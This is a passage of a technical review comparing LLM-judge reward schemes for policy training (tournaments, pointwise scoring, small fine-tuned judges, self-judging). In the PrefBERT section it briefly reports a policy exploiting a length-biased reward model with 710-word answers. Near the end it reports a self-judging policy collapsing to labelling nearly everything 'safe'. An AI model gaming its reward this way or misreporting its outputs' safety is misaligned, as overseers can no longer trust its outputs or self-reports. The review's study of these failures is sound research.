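NVIDIA adopted the ring for Nemotron 3 Nano but went back to comparing all pairs for Nemotron-Cascade 2, in March 2026, for the sake of signal quality. In October 2026, a report on a model for Indian languages described a ring of 16 comparisons instead of all 120 pairs.

The concern about signal quality is supported by how few values the reward can take. Each rollout is compared only with its two neighbours, so its reward can only be 0, ½ or 1. If the judge makes no mistakes, a rollout gets 1 when it is the best of the three, which happens a third of the time. On average, 2.7 rollouts therefore tie for the top reward in a ring of 8, and 5.3 in a ring of 16.

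If DPO pairs a random joint winner with a random joint loser, their average gap in quality is about 1.7 standard deviations. This hardly changes with group size, because a winner has still beaten only two others. In a full comparison, the gap grows from 2.85 standard deviations with 8 rollouts to 3.53 with 16. A team that adopts a ring in order to run more rollouts would gain almost nothing from them under DPO.

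Using a random rollout as the pivot has nearly the same weakness. With an error-free judge that only names winners, the gap is 1.69 for 8 rollouts and 1.75 for 16.

GRPO handles these ties better, but two verdicts per rollout are still noisy. If each verdict is equally likely to go either way, their average has a standard deviation of 0.35, compared with 0.19 for the seven verdicts in a full comparison of eight. A good rollout gets 0 if both its neighbours are very good, and a mediocre one gets 1 if both are bad. Aggarwal and colleagues use a common rival to avoid this dependence on which neighbours a rollout happens to get. The noise should average out over many prompts, so the ring makes learning slower and noisier but doesn't push the policy in a wrong direction.

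### From GRPO to online DPO

The finding most likely to carry over is that comparing a response with different opponents measures its quality more accurately than judging it repeatedly against the same one. Both training methods need that accuracy. The benefit of larger groups should carry over too, provided that the scheme can find the best and worst responses in a larger group, which is possible with a knockout but not with a ring.

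The tournaments' lead over the full comparison is less likely to carry over to DPO. Even when every verdict is right, a knockout gives different rewards from a full comparison. With eight rollouts, the winner gets 3 points, the runner-up 2, each losing semi-finalist 1 and the other four 0. GRPO turns these into an advantage of 2.02 for the winner and −0.83 for each of the bottom four. In a full comparison, the best rollout gets 1.53 and the worst −1.53. A knockout therefore puts more weight on imitating the best answer and less on avoiding the worst. That may help with research reports, which would explain how a scheme with less information could train a better policy. DPO ignores the size of the rewards, so this benefit would disappear.

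The simple knockout is poor at choosing the rejected answer for DPO, because it finds the best rollout but leaves half the group tied for last place. A random first-round loser is on average only 0.56 standard deviations below the mean, whereas Xiao and colleagues found that rejected answers two standard deviations below the mean worked best. Repeating the knockout shrinks the tie slowly. With an error-free judge, an average of 2.9 of eight rollouts still have no points after two knockouts, and 2.3 after three.

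A Swiss tournament solves this problem because the losers keep playing. With 8 rollouts and no judgment errors, the best rollout is the only one to win all three of its matches, and the worst is the only one to lose all three. The tournament finds the same pair as the full comparison with 12 calls instead of 28, or 32 instead of 120 for 16 rollouts. The Swiss format did poorly in Zhang and colleagues' table, but there it had to rank the whole group for a method similar to GRPO. Leaving out matches between rollouts that already have both a win and a loss would turn it into the pairing method that needs only 10 calls for 8 rollouts.

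Real judges make mistakes, and elimination is less forgiving than averaging. If every verdict has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the best of eight rollouts wins all three of its matches only 73 per cent of the time. The Bradley-Terry example of four rollouts, A to D, with strengths 8, 4, 2 and 1 shows how much this matters for DPO:

| Scheme | Judge calls | No pair | Better one chosen | Worse one chosen | A chosen, D rejected |
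|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full comparison | 6 | 0% | 91% | 9% | 34% |
| Swiss, two rounds | 4 | 0% | 91% | 9% | 34% |
| Ring | 4 | 6% | 85% | 9% | 29% |
| Knockout | 3 | 0% | 83% | 17% | 24% |
| Random rollout as pivot | 3 | 0% | 80% | 20% | 21% |
| Outside pivot of strength 3 | 4 | 9% | 69% | 22% | 16% |

The Swiss tournament matches the full comparison to the nearest per cent with two thirds of the calls. Its second round compares the two winners with each other and the two losers with each other, and these matches decide the pair that DPO needs. The full comparison also uses calls on matches that rarely change that pair. The outside pivot does worst, although it uses as many calls as the Swiss tournament. A random rollout from the group is a better pivot and needs one call fewer.

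The example makes the ring look better than it would with a larger group. The ring covers four of the six possible pairs in a group of four, but only 16 of the 120 in a group of 16. The example also assumes that each verdict is an independent draw.

In FAIR's quality runs, a Swiss tournament of 16 rollouts would need 8,192 calls per training step instead of 30,720. At the speed of Zhou and colleagues' lighter judge, they would take about 25 seconds instead of 94. The calls would have to run in four successive rounds, but each round has 2,048 calls, enough to keep a moderate number of GPUs busy. Although the reduction in calls is certain, the effect on the trained model is still a prediction, because none of the four papers trained a policy with online DPO on pairs chosen this way.

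## Can each rollout be scored on its own?

A Swiss tournament still needs 32 comparisons for 16 rollouts, spread over four rounds. Pointwise scoring needs only 16 calls, and each can run as soon as its rollout is finished. It is unclear, though, whether a judge can recognise good text without another text to compare it with.

### From a written critique to a single pass

The slowest kind of pointwise judge writes a critique and then a score. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that lists six criteria, from following instructions to safety, and describes each band of a 0-to-10 scale.

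A faster judge answers one question with one token. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, work from NVIDIA, fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to read a response and a principle, such as "avoidance of repetition", and to answer only whether the response satisfies it. The reward comes from the probabilities of the two possible answers:

$$r = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$$

A "yes" with 99 per cent probability gives a reward of 4.6 and one with 60 per cent gives 0.4, so two rollouts that both pass can still get different rewards.

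A scalar reward model is just as quick, but its training data fix what it rewards, so changing the criterion means training it again.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues put the one-pass models at under 0.1 seconds per task and reasoning judges at over 10. The gap was far smaller in Song and colleagues' training runs, where each judge was based on Qwen3-32B and had eight GPUs to itself:

| Judge | Judging time per step | Training the policy | Training the judge |
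|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 133 s | 38 h | 21 h |
| IRPM (pointwise, with critique) | 210 s | 47 h | 82 h |
| RM-R1 (pairwise, with reasoning) | 560 s | 108 h | 60 h |

Judging with written critiques took only 1.6 times as long as judging in a single pass. Song and colleagues don't explain why the scalar model took 133 seconds. All three judges had to read answers of up to 8,192 tokens, which may account for much of that time. With batching, most of the wait for any single call overlaps with other calls, so a hundredfold difference in the time for one verdict is a poor guide to the time for a training step.

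### Learning to score from pairs

Most human preference data record only which of two answers is better, so they contain no scores for a pointwise judge to imitate. IRPM instead trains the judge by comparing scores between groups of critiques. For each pair of answers, the judge writes four critiques of the better answer and four of the worse one, each ending in a score, and never sees the two answers together. A critique of the better answer receives a reward of 1 if its score is above the worse answer's average score, and −1 otherwise. A critique of the worse answer receives a reward of 1 if its score is below the better answer's average.

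Suppose the better answer gets scores of 8, 7, 7 and 5, and the worse one gets 7, 6, 5 and 4. The averages are 6.75 and 5.5. The better answer's 5 is below 5.5 and the worse answer's 7 is above 6.75, so those two judgments earn −1 and the other six earn 1. GRPO, which here trains the judge, then makes the critiques behind those two scores less probable. If the human annotators rated an answer "much better", its score must exceed the other answer's average by more than one point to earn 1.

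The method extends the Bradley-Terry model to scores that vary from one sample to the next. With $G$ scores for each answer, the estimated probability that the better answer wins is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{G^2}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\sigma\left(s_i^{\text{better}} - s_j^{\text{worse}}\right)$$

Song and colleagues also tried using the terms of this sum directly as rewards, and training collapsed. That reward keeps growing as the scores move apart, even once their order is right, so the judge pushed its scores towards the extremes. Comparing each score with the other group's average removes the incentive to widen the gap further.

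They then trained three kinds of judge from Qwen3-32B on the same 21,000 preference pairs. RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices subtle errors and ignores differences in style. JudgeBench contains 350 difficult pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 74.3 | 68.9 | 71.6 |
| IRPM | 79.6 | 74.6 | 77.1 |
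| Pairwise, with reasoning | 84.3 | 71.1 | 77.7 |

IRPM nearly matched the pairwise judge on average and clearly beat the scalar model. When it scored every answer twice and averaged the scores, it reached 84.0 on RM-Bench and 75.1 on JudgeBench. Scoring 16 rollouts twice takes 32 calls, about a quarter of the 120 needed to compare every pair. However, the pairwise judge made only one attempt in this test. In a separate comparison of 8-billion-parameter judges with equal training budgets, the pairwise judge led by 0.9 to 1.9 points.

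Song and colleagues also trained policies with GRPO. Qwen2.5-7B started at 47.9 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and reached 54.0 with IRPM, ahead of the policies trained with a scalar reward model and with RRM, a pairwise judge. They claim to beat RM-R1 only with a version that averaged four scores per answer, which reached 56.6. IRPM needed 8 calls per prompt and RRM 32, because RRM compared each of eight answers with four others. Comparing every pair once would take only 28 calls, so the fourfold saving is partly due to RRM's inefficient comparison scheme.

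A 14-billion-parameter policy trained with IRPM scored 65.0 on MMLU-Pro, close to the 66.6 of a policy trained with access to the correct answers. These results are encouraging for questions that have a correct answer, but they don't show whether a solo judge can train a policy to write coherent prose.

### Pointwise and pairwise judges with the same training

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, make the closest comparison of pointwise and pairwise judges. They trained Llama judges on 22,000 synthetic preference pairs, and the pointwise judge was rewarded when it scored the two answers separately and gave the better one the higher score. They conclude that the pointwise judge is better, but they count a pairwise verdict as correct only if the judge picks the right answer whichever answer is shown first.

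That is a strict standard for training, where a full comparison usually runs the judge once per pair. For a fairer comparison, the third column in the table below gives the pairwise judge's average accuracy over the two orders, and the last column counts half of the pointwise judge's ties as correct, as if a coin flip decided them. PPE Correctness consists of answers whose correctness a program can check.

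| Test | Judge size | Pairwise, one order | Pairwise, both orders | Pointwise | Pointwise, ties split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 8B | 58.3 | 43.9 | 53.8 | 58.5 |
| PPE Correctness | 70B | 72.6 | 61.2 | 65.0 | 71.9 |
| JudgeBench | 8B | 58.5 | 45.4 | 57.7 | 61.7 |
| JudgeBench | 70B | 70.8 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 68.3 |

By this measure, the two formats are about equally accurate, with the pointwise judge slightly more accurate at 8 billion parameters and slightly less accurate at 70 billion. Its outputs were also shorter, typically 300 to 400 tokens, compared with about 500 for most pairwise versions. Scoring 16 rollouts at 350 tokens each takes 5,600 tokens, while comparing all 120 pairs at 500 tokens per verdict takes 60,000.

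Equal accuracy on single pairs doesn't make the final rewards equally good, because a full comparison of 16 rollouts averages 15 verdicts on each, while a pointwise judge gives each rollout one score unless the program calls it again. For DPO, the effect is easy to estimate if the errors are random and normally distributed, since the gap in quality between the chosen and the rejected answer is then proportional to the correlation between score and quality. A judge with a correlation of 0.56 puts two random rollouts in the right order only 69 per cent of the time, but with eight rollouts it gives a gap of 1.60 standard deviations, the same as an error-free pivot at even odds. With 16 rollouts and 80 per cent accuracy on pairs, the gap is 2.85 standard deviations, as large as in an error-free full comparison of eight.

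Rollouts from one policy are often closer in quality than benchmark answers, so a judge may be less accurate in training. Still, the pivot is easy to beat, and a moderately accurate solo judge should do so with the same number of calls.

A team also doesn't have to choose one format before training a judge. A 2026 poster by Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues reports that a version of J1 trained on both formats outperforms judges trained on either alone.

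### The case for pairwise signals

Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Elo-Evolve*, argue that comparisons give a cleaner signal than scores. If each solo score has an error with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{abs}}$, the difference between two scores has an error of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_{\text{abs}}$. A direct comparison with error $\sigma_{\text{comp}}$ is therefore more reliable when

$$\sigma_{\text{comp}} < \sqrt{2}\,\sigma_{\text{abs}}$$

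To check this, they had Qwen3-14B judge creative writing that experts had graded from 1 to 5. They estimated an error of 35.65 for ranking by scores and 7.85 for direct comparison, a ratio of 4.5.

Both errors are larger than the whole range of the grades. The judge's solo scores had almost no relation to the experts' grades (an R² of 0.003). The figure of 35.65 comes from dividing by the slope of that relation, 0.028, so a slightly different slope would change the figure a lot. In direct comparisons, the same judge was right 55 to 64 per cent of the time. The test establishes that an untrained judge of this size can be nearly useless at scoring creative writing and still be a little better than chance at comparing it.

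Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on both kinds of signal. In the pairwise runs, Qwen3-14B compared each rollout once with a stored answer from another model, which makes that answer an outside pivot and costs no more calls than solo scoring. Three runs kept the same opponent throughout. In a fourth, the program gave the policy and its opponents Elo ratings, as in chess, and mostly picked opponents whose rating was close to the policy's. After 500 steps the results were:

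| Training signal | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.4 | 33.6 | 7.84 |
| Solo scores | 49.0 | 37.4 | 7.79 |
| Against Qwen2.5-14B | 48.2 | 35.8 | 7.99 |
| Against Qwen2.5-32B | 51.2 | 35.6 | 7.89 |
| Against Qwen3-8B | 46.5 | 34.3 | 7.86 |
| Opponents chosen by Elo rating | 51.2 | 38.0 | 7.82 |

Solo scores beat two of the three fixed opponents on AlpacaEval 2, and all three after the adjustment for length. They came last only on MT-Bench, a test of conversation over several turns, where the differences are small. These results only partly fit the clear hierarchy that Zhao and colleagues see, with solo scores at the bottom, fixed opponents in the middle and Elo-chosen opponents at the top.

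The solo scores also came from a different model, the scalar reward model WorldPM, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the judgment format from that of the judge's quality. The pairwise runs gave no reward to any response more than 300 words longer than its opponent's. Solo scoring has no opponent, so it can't use this safeguard directly. Elo-chosen opponents beat solo scores by 2.2 points, or 0.6 after adjustment, which is too small a lead to be conclusive with one run of each. The Elo method may be more useful for fixing the pivot, since it replaces an opponent that has become too weak.

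### Ties, drift and saturation

A judge that gives whole or half points often gives two rollouts the same score. The J1 judges tied on 8 to 17 per cent of pairs and IRPM on 8.2 per cent. Averaging two samples cut IRPM's ties to 2.3 per cent, and averaging eight cut them to 0.47 per cent. Using the probability of a "yes" as the score almost eliminates ties and takes only one token, although a tiny difference in probability may not reflect a real difference in quality.

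Another objection is that scores mean different things for different prompts. Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out that a score of −14.5 from a Bradley-Terry reward model can only be interpreted next to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. This is a serious defect in a model meant to judge whether an answer is good enough. It matters much less in online DPO and GRPO, where a shift shared by all rollouts of a prompt cancels out. Inconsistent scales do harm when the program adds scores from several judges, as Tan and colleagues did with factuality and quality, because the scale of each score then determines its weight.

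Scores can also saturate. If 95 per cent of a policy's rollouts are safe, all 16 in a group pass a perfect yes-or-no safety check 44 per cent of the time. If 99 per cent are safe, this rises to 85 per cent. Saturation is mostly harmless for safety, since there is little left to learn from a group with no unsafe text, but for quality it would stop training while the policy could still improve. The difference of log-probabilities helps because it separates a 99 per cent "yes" (4.6) from a 99.9 per cent one (6.9). This matters only for GRPO, since DPO would form the same pair from the plain probabilities.

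### The price of a rubric

A rubric, or list of specific criteria, gives a judge scoring one rollout at a time something firmer to apply than a general impression. But checking each criterion in a separate call can take more calls than comparing every pair of rollouts. Zhou and colleagues' medical rubrics average 11.5 criteria, so scoring 16 rollouts would take 184 calls instead of 120, and scoring eight would take 92 instead of 28. Separate checks need fewer calls only if the rubric has at most seven criteria for 16 rollouts, or three for eight.

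Two designs limit the computation that rubrics need. IRPM puts all six criteria in one prompt and has the judge give a single overall score, which doesn't show how the judge weighed them. The NVIDIA model takes one principle per call but outputs only one token. Its prompt places the principle after the response, so a cache can reuse the computation for everything before the principle, and a dozen questions about one rollout need little more computation than one.

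A reference answer makes the prompt longer but requires no extra judge calls. It gives the judge facts to check against, so the judge doesn't have to rely on memory. Without a reference answer, GPT-OSS-120B flagged hallucinations in far too many human-written continuations.

### Which qualities can a judge score alone?

Wang, Zeng and colleagues tested their judges on each quality separately. The first four rows come from RM-Bench and the others from PrincipleBench, a set of 487 pairs in which three human annotators agreed on whether each response satisfied a principle.

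| Quality | One-token judge | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 96.9 | 95.5 |
| Chat | 85.3 | 80.4 |
| Mathematics | 81.9 | 92.0 |
| Code | 70.4 | 77.0 |
| Factual accuracy | 89.4 | 84.0 |
| Clarity | 90.6 | 84.4 |
| Relevance | 94.9 | 79.7 |
| No repetition | 100 | 82.1 |

The one-token judge did better on every task that didn't require working through a problem. Its base model, Llama 70B, was larger than the reasoning judge's Qwen3-32B, so the table doesn't prove that reasoning makes judgments worse. The test gave the judges a suitable principle for each category. When "accuracy of information" was the principle for every category, the one-token judge's safety score fell to 92.2, so whoever writes the principle has to know what to look for.

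Safety is the clearest case for scoring each rollout on its own, because whether a text is safe usually doesn't depend on the other rollouts. Factuality against a reference is similar, and the FAIR runs already scored both this way. A judge can also see repetition in a single text, and repetition was the measure on which the pivot lost most in quality training. A one-token repetition check on every rollout might recover part of that loss, and would take 16 very short calls per passage.

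Overall quality is harder to judge one rollout at a time. Training on solo scores can still improve it. When Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with their reasoning judge, its score on Arena-Hard v2, a test of difficult user requests, rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 when they used a scalar reward model. However, they did not include a pairwise run. In Aggarwal and colleagues' experiments on open-ended prompts, pairwise judging trained better policies than solo scores did, though the judge was weak. Two fluent continuations of the same passage may both deserve an 8, and a judge that never compares them can miss the small difference between them.

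## How much is lost with a smaller, fine-tuned judge?

Another way to make judging faster is to give the same comparisons to a smaller model. Small language models tend to judge poorly until trained for the task. FAIR trained one, used it in place of GPT-OSS-120B, and compared the resulting policies.

### Training data from spoiled text

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge quality by training it on pairs of texts. They made the pairs without human labels. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was given a passage and its original continuation, and rewrote the continuation to be very similar but contain factual errors or unsafe content. The original counted as the better text. Showing each pair in both orders gave 75,432 training examples.

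The 70B model judged the safety of each continuation eight times, and the team kept only the continuations on which all eight verdicts agreed. This filter left 3,192 examples with fairly reliable labels, but it also removed the borderline continuations, which a safety judge is most likely to get wrong.

The team then trained the judge with GRPO for 500 steps on 64 GPUs. For each example, the judge wrote 16 judgments, each with brief reasoning before the verdict, and each judgment received a reward of 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. No one had to supply examples of good reasoning. Safety was easy to learn, with an average reward of about 0.94 after 100 steps, while performance on quality kept improving until the end of training.

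Before training, the 8B model picked the original continuation in 45 to 56 per cent of pairs, depending on the source of the text, which is close to chance. A version of the same model that had learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 scored 53 to 64 per cent. The untrained 70B model scored 66 to 85 per cent, although it was judging the kind of spoiled text that it produces itself. After training, the small judge was right on more than 90 per cent of held-out validation examples. It could outperform the model that made its training data because spoiling a text is easier than spotting a spoiled one, and the pairs are labelled automatically.

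That 90 per cent probably overstates how accurate the judge is during policy training. The validation examples were made in the same way as the training examples, so each pair contains an original text and the 70B model's edit of it. A judge could score well by learning to recognise that model's edits. In policy training, it has to compare two continuations written by a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, and neither is an edited copy. Tan and colleagues don't report the small judge's accuracy on such pairs.

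### What the policy lost

The table repeats three of the earlier quality runs with GPT-OSS-120B and adds the one with the small judge:

| Judge | Rollouts | Scheme | Comparisons | Win rate | Coherence | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | – | 50.0 | 50.0 | 47.6 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 8B | 8 | Full comparison | 28 | 72.1 | 72.7 | 49.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 | Full comparison | 28 | 84.3 | 86.8 | 51.1 |
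| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 | Pivot | 8 | 72.1 | 67.7 | 49.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4 | Full comparison | 6 | 75.5 | 71.2 | 49.9 |

Tan and colleagues describe the small judge as "not far behind". That is generous. It cost 12.2 points of win rate, 14.1 of coherence and 1.5 on the standard tests. The pivot produced exactly the same win rate and the same score on the standard tests, and there the team calls the result a deterioration. (The scores on individual benchmarks differ, so these really are two separate policies.)

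Part of the gap in win rate may come from the evaluator, again GPT-OSS-120B, which here clearly favours the policy trained on its own verdicts. But on the standard benchmarks, which need no judge, using the small judge lost 1.5 points of a possible gain of 3.5, or 43 per cent, compared with 36 per cent of the gain in win rate and 38 per cent of the gain in coherence. Bias in the evaluator therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause, although each figure comes from a single run and 1.5 points is a small difference. The policy trained with the small judge was behind on six of the eight benchmarks, most clearly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions (67.5 against 70.9), and slightly ahead on the other two.

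The large loss in coherence (here, avoiding repetition) may be related to the training data. The 70B model was prompted to add errors and unsafe content to otherwise fluent text, so the data probably contained few examples of the loops that small policies fall into. If this explanation is right, adding continuations with artificial repetition would be an easy fix, but the team did not test it.

Quality was also lower with smaller judges in two of the experiments described earlier. In *RRC*, AlpacaEval 2 scores were 2 to 4 points lower with the 3-billion-parameter judge than with the 8-billion-parameter one, though the number of queries may also have differed. Zhou and colleagues' medical policy scored 7.5 points lower with the lighter judge. Neither comparison includes a judge as strong as today's best models, so the loss relative to those could be larger.

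### Was the small judge any cheaper?

Llama-3.1-8B has fewer parameters than GPT-OSS-120B but needs about 1.6 times as much computation per token, and it trained a worse policy. If the outputs were equally long and the team asked every question five times, as in the safety runs, the small judge needed about eight times as much computation overall.

The small judge compares even less favourably with the run with four rollouts, which used six calls to GPT-OSS-120B. That run's policy had a higher win rate and a higher score on the standard tests than the policy from the run with 28 calls to the small judge. The small judge's policy was ahead only in coherence, by 1.5 points.

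The difference in calls grew in later safety experiments. A rollout counted as safe under the small judge only if eight verdicts agreed, whereas GPT-OSS-120B gave one verdict. Judging 16 rollouts therefore took 128 safety calls with the small judge and 16 with GPT-OSS-120B. Tan and colleagues don't explain why they treated the judges differently, but they presumably trusted a single verdict from the small judge less.

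The 8B judge's main advantage was that it fitted on the policy's own server of eight H200 GPUs, while GPT-OSS-120B needed separate machines. A team with only one such server may have to use the smaller judge. For a team that rents GPUs by the hour, the 8B judge may not be cheaper, because the cost depends on the total GPU time each arrangement uses.

### Safety verdicts

There is little sign of a loss in safety. Tan and colleagues trained policies with four rollouts under each judge and tested them on five sets of safety prompts. They conclude that a small fine-tuned judge is enough, because the policies did equally well on four sets and the policy trained with the small judge did better on the fifth.

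Their figures for this comparison are inconsistent, however. One table puts the small judge's policy ahead on four of the five sets, by up to 8.5 points. Another gives lower scores for what appears to be the same policy, and four of these exactly match the large judge's scores, which looks like a copying error. Either way, the small judge does at least as well as the large one.

A separate test on XSTest-unsafe, a set of plainly harmful requests, points in the same direction. The policy trained with the small judge gave safe answers 56.8 per cent of the time on average, and the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B 48.8 per cent. With 200 prompts and one run of each, a difference of eight points is only weak evidence that the small judge is better, and it could also come from the difference in the number of verdicts used, eight against one. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the small judge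 is much worse.

The contrast with quality makes sense because safety needs one verdict on one text, and the small judge learned it in a fifth of the training steps. Most people could also tell a plainly unsafe text from a safe one more easily than rank two mediocre paragraphs. FAIR's results therefore support using a small judge for safety and a large one for quality, though the team did not try this combination.

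### A policy that judges its own text

In the same work, Tan and colleagues also teach the 1.4-billion-parameter policy to judge itself. In a step they call post-thinking, the policy writes a short critique and a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after each continuation.

The policy learns both skills together. The fine-tuned 8B judge assesses the rollouts as before, and its verdicts determine the DPO pair. The judge has already written a critique of each text in the pair, so the program uses one of those critiques as a model answer and trains the policy to reproduce it, token by token. The total loss is

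$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{continuation}) + \omega\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{critique})$$

where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary imitation of a given text, and the weight $\omega$ is 5 in these runs. The critiques require no extra judge calls.

To test the result, the team had the policy write eight continuations of each prompt and judge each one eight times, then kept the continuation with the best average verdict. GPT-OSS-120B graded the outcome. For the policy trained with 16 rollouts, the percentages of safe answers were:

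| Who selects from the eight continuations | All safety tests | XSTest-unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| No one (average continuation) | 95.6 | 65.2 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 8B | 97.0 | 76.5 |
| The policy itself | 98.2 | 88.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.4 | 97.0 |

The policy came within 1.2 points of a judge about 86 times its size. But most of the prompts were easy, since even an average continuation was safe 95.6 per cent of the time. On the harmful requests, the policy was 8.5 points behind GPT-OSS-120B. That model was also the grader, which gave it the advantage of selecting by its own standard.

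Although the verdict was only about safety, selection also improved the text in other ways. The win rate on ordinary passages was 77.9 for the selected continuations and 71.3 when the policy chose the most probable next token.

None of this makes training faster. The policy selects from finished answers after training, but a small external judge still had to score every rollout during training, with eight safety and eight quality judgments for each one. Replacing that judge with the policy's own verdicts would be a different experiment. The policy would be rewarded for text it already rates highly, so errors in its judgments would go uncorrected.

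The mathematics experiments illustrate those blind spots. The team replaced the language-model judge with a program that checks answers, and rewarded an 8-billion-parameter policy when its verdict on its own solution matched the program's. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the policy accepted 95.5 per cent of its correct solutions but caught only 45.3 per cent of the wrong ones. It sometimes worked through the problem again, made the same mistake, and approved the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions outside its training, its verdicts were right 51.8 per cent of the time, close to chance.

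On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the median critique was 84 tokens long and the median solution 815. If a policy could learn to judge other models' texts as well as its own, verdicts of that length would take much less compute than those of a separate large model.

### A general judge from 10,000 examples

FAIR trained its small judge for two tasks on nearly 80,000 examples. In *Think-J*, work mainly from Alibaba, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) trained more general judges on about 9,800 pairs.

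They began with 10,000 pairs from a public preference dataset and kept those on which a judge failed at least once in three attempts. Removing near-duplicates and doubtful labels left 707 pairs. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning for each, and the small model learned to imitate it. They then trained the model with GRPO on a larger set of human preferences, rewarding the right verdict and penalising the wrong format.

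The results on RewardBench, a test of how often a judge prefers the better answer, were:

| Base model | Untrained | After the 707 examples | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 68.8 | 76.5 | 84.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.4 | 80.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.5 | – | 90.5 |

Training brought the 7B judge almost level with an untrained 32B model. With the same training, the 32B model scored about five points higher than the 7B judge.

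The reasoning was not always worth the extra computation. Huang and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B on the same preference data to output only a score, and it reached 83.9, almost the same as the 84.1 with reasoning. A team that needs millions of verdicts would choose the score-only model. With Qwen2.5-7B, though, the score-only model reached just 77.3, eight points below the reasoning judge. Reasoning also helped when the training labels were poor. On the lower-quality parts of another dataset, the score-only model's accuracy fell below chance, while the reasoning judge's stayed fairly stable.

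Fine-tuning can even make a small judge worse. When the team trained Llama-3-8B to imitate correct verdicts without reasoning, its score dropped from 68.8 to 54.6. Older specialised judges can also do poorly on data unlike their training data. JudgeLM-33B, which was trained on 100,000 examples, scored 66.6 on RewardBench, 20 points below a 32B model that had not been fine-tuned as a judge. On the reasoning questions it scored 39.7, which is below chance. According to Huang and colleagues, the developers of such judges mostly tested them on data similar to their training data, and on that data the judges rivalled the best commercial models.

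All of these figures measure the judge. Huang and colleagues did not train a policy with any of their judges, so their results don't show how much a five-point difference on RewardBench would affect the quality of a policy trained with the judge.

### PrefBERT

The smallest judge tested in policy training is PrefBERT, a model with 150 million parameters from *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025). It reads a reference answer and a new answer in one pass and outputs a number between 0 and 1, without generating any text. It was trained on 19,000 answers with quality ratings from 1 to 5, rescaled to that range. It needs about 1/34 as much arithmetic per token as GPT-OSS-120B.

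Li and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on explanations, everyday instructions and longer texts, with four rollouts per prompt. For comparison they trained the same model with a 3-billion-parameter reward model and with two older formulas. ROUGE-L measures how much of the reference's wording reappears in the answer, and BERTScore how similar the words are in meaning. GPT-4 and four of the researchers then rated answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage that received at least 4:

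| Training signal | GPT-4 | Researchers | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 53.2 | 37.8 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 40.7 | 41.7 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 47.9 | 41.5 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 70.7 | 51.0 | 258 |
| 3B reward model | 71.6 | 31.7 | 710 |

GPT-4 rated the policies trained with PrefBERT and with the reward model 20 times its size almost equally. Human raters strongly preferred the PrefBERT policy, because the larger model had rewarded length and its policy wrote 710-word answers. These also added about ten hours to training. A judge can therefore affect training speed more by changing the length of the rollouts than by the time it takes to read them.

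The human ratings call for some caution because the raters were among the paper's own researchers and covered only 150 prompts, though they did not know which model had written each answer. The PrefBERT policy's reported average rating is 3.36 overall but 3.5 or more on each of the three kinds of prompt, so at least one of these averages must be wrong.

Li and colleagues did not run a large judge, so their results can't show how much is lost by using a small one. They name this as a limitation and expect a stronger judge to do better. Their results do show that a very small judge can improve a policy, and that among small judges, parameter count is a poor guide to which is best.

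PrefBERT needs a reference for every prompt. FAIR's method has one, because every passage comes with its original continuation. However, a good continuation can be very different from the original, and PrefBERT doesn't take the prompt as input. It could not detect that a continuation contradicts the passage unless the reference happened to reveal it. PrefBERT may suit factual questions, where good answers resemble each other, better than open-ended text.

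### Keeping the judge up to date

Training a small judge takes a moderate amount of compute if one training run is enough. Assuming that each of FAIR's 500 steps used 256 examples, the judge wrote about 2 million judgments. Learning from a token takes roughly three times as much compute as writing it, so the whole run was equivalent to about 8 million ordinary calls. By comparison, fully comparing eight rollouts takes 14.3 million calls over a policy run. One judge can also serve many policies. Training a judge for a single policy may be less worthwhile. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the judge that wrote critiques took longer to train than the policy.

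Using a fine-tuned judge takes more compute if it has to be retrained as the policy changes. Early rollouts have many obvious faults, while later ones differ in subtler ways that may be missing from the judge's training data. Two full retrainings during FAIR's run would take more compute than all the judging, although a short update would probably be enough. Updating the judge also requires new labels. Spoiling a good text produces a pair with a known winner, but a better judge or a person has to compare two new rollouts to label them.

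Tan and colleagues kept their 8B judge fixed, so they did not measure how quickly it goes out of date. Their self-judging policy learned from critiques of its own latest text at every step. It then selected safe continuations better than the 8B judge that had taught it, by 12 points on the harmful requests. Fresh training data may be one reason.

Training on current rollouts can also ruin a judge. As the policy became safer, most pairs contained two safe texts, and the policy learned to answer "safe" almost regardless of what it had written. On a test set that was half unsafe, it called fewer than 10 per cent of the texts unsafe. The team solved this by training the verdicts only on pairs with one safe and one unsafe text, which brought the accuracy to about 86 per cent. A small judge updated during training would need a similar safeguard, and would have fewer useful examples as the policy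 improved.

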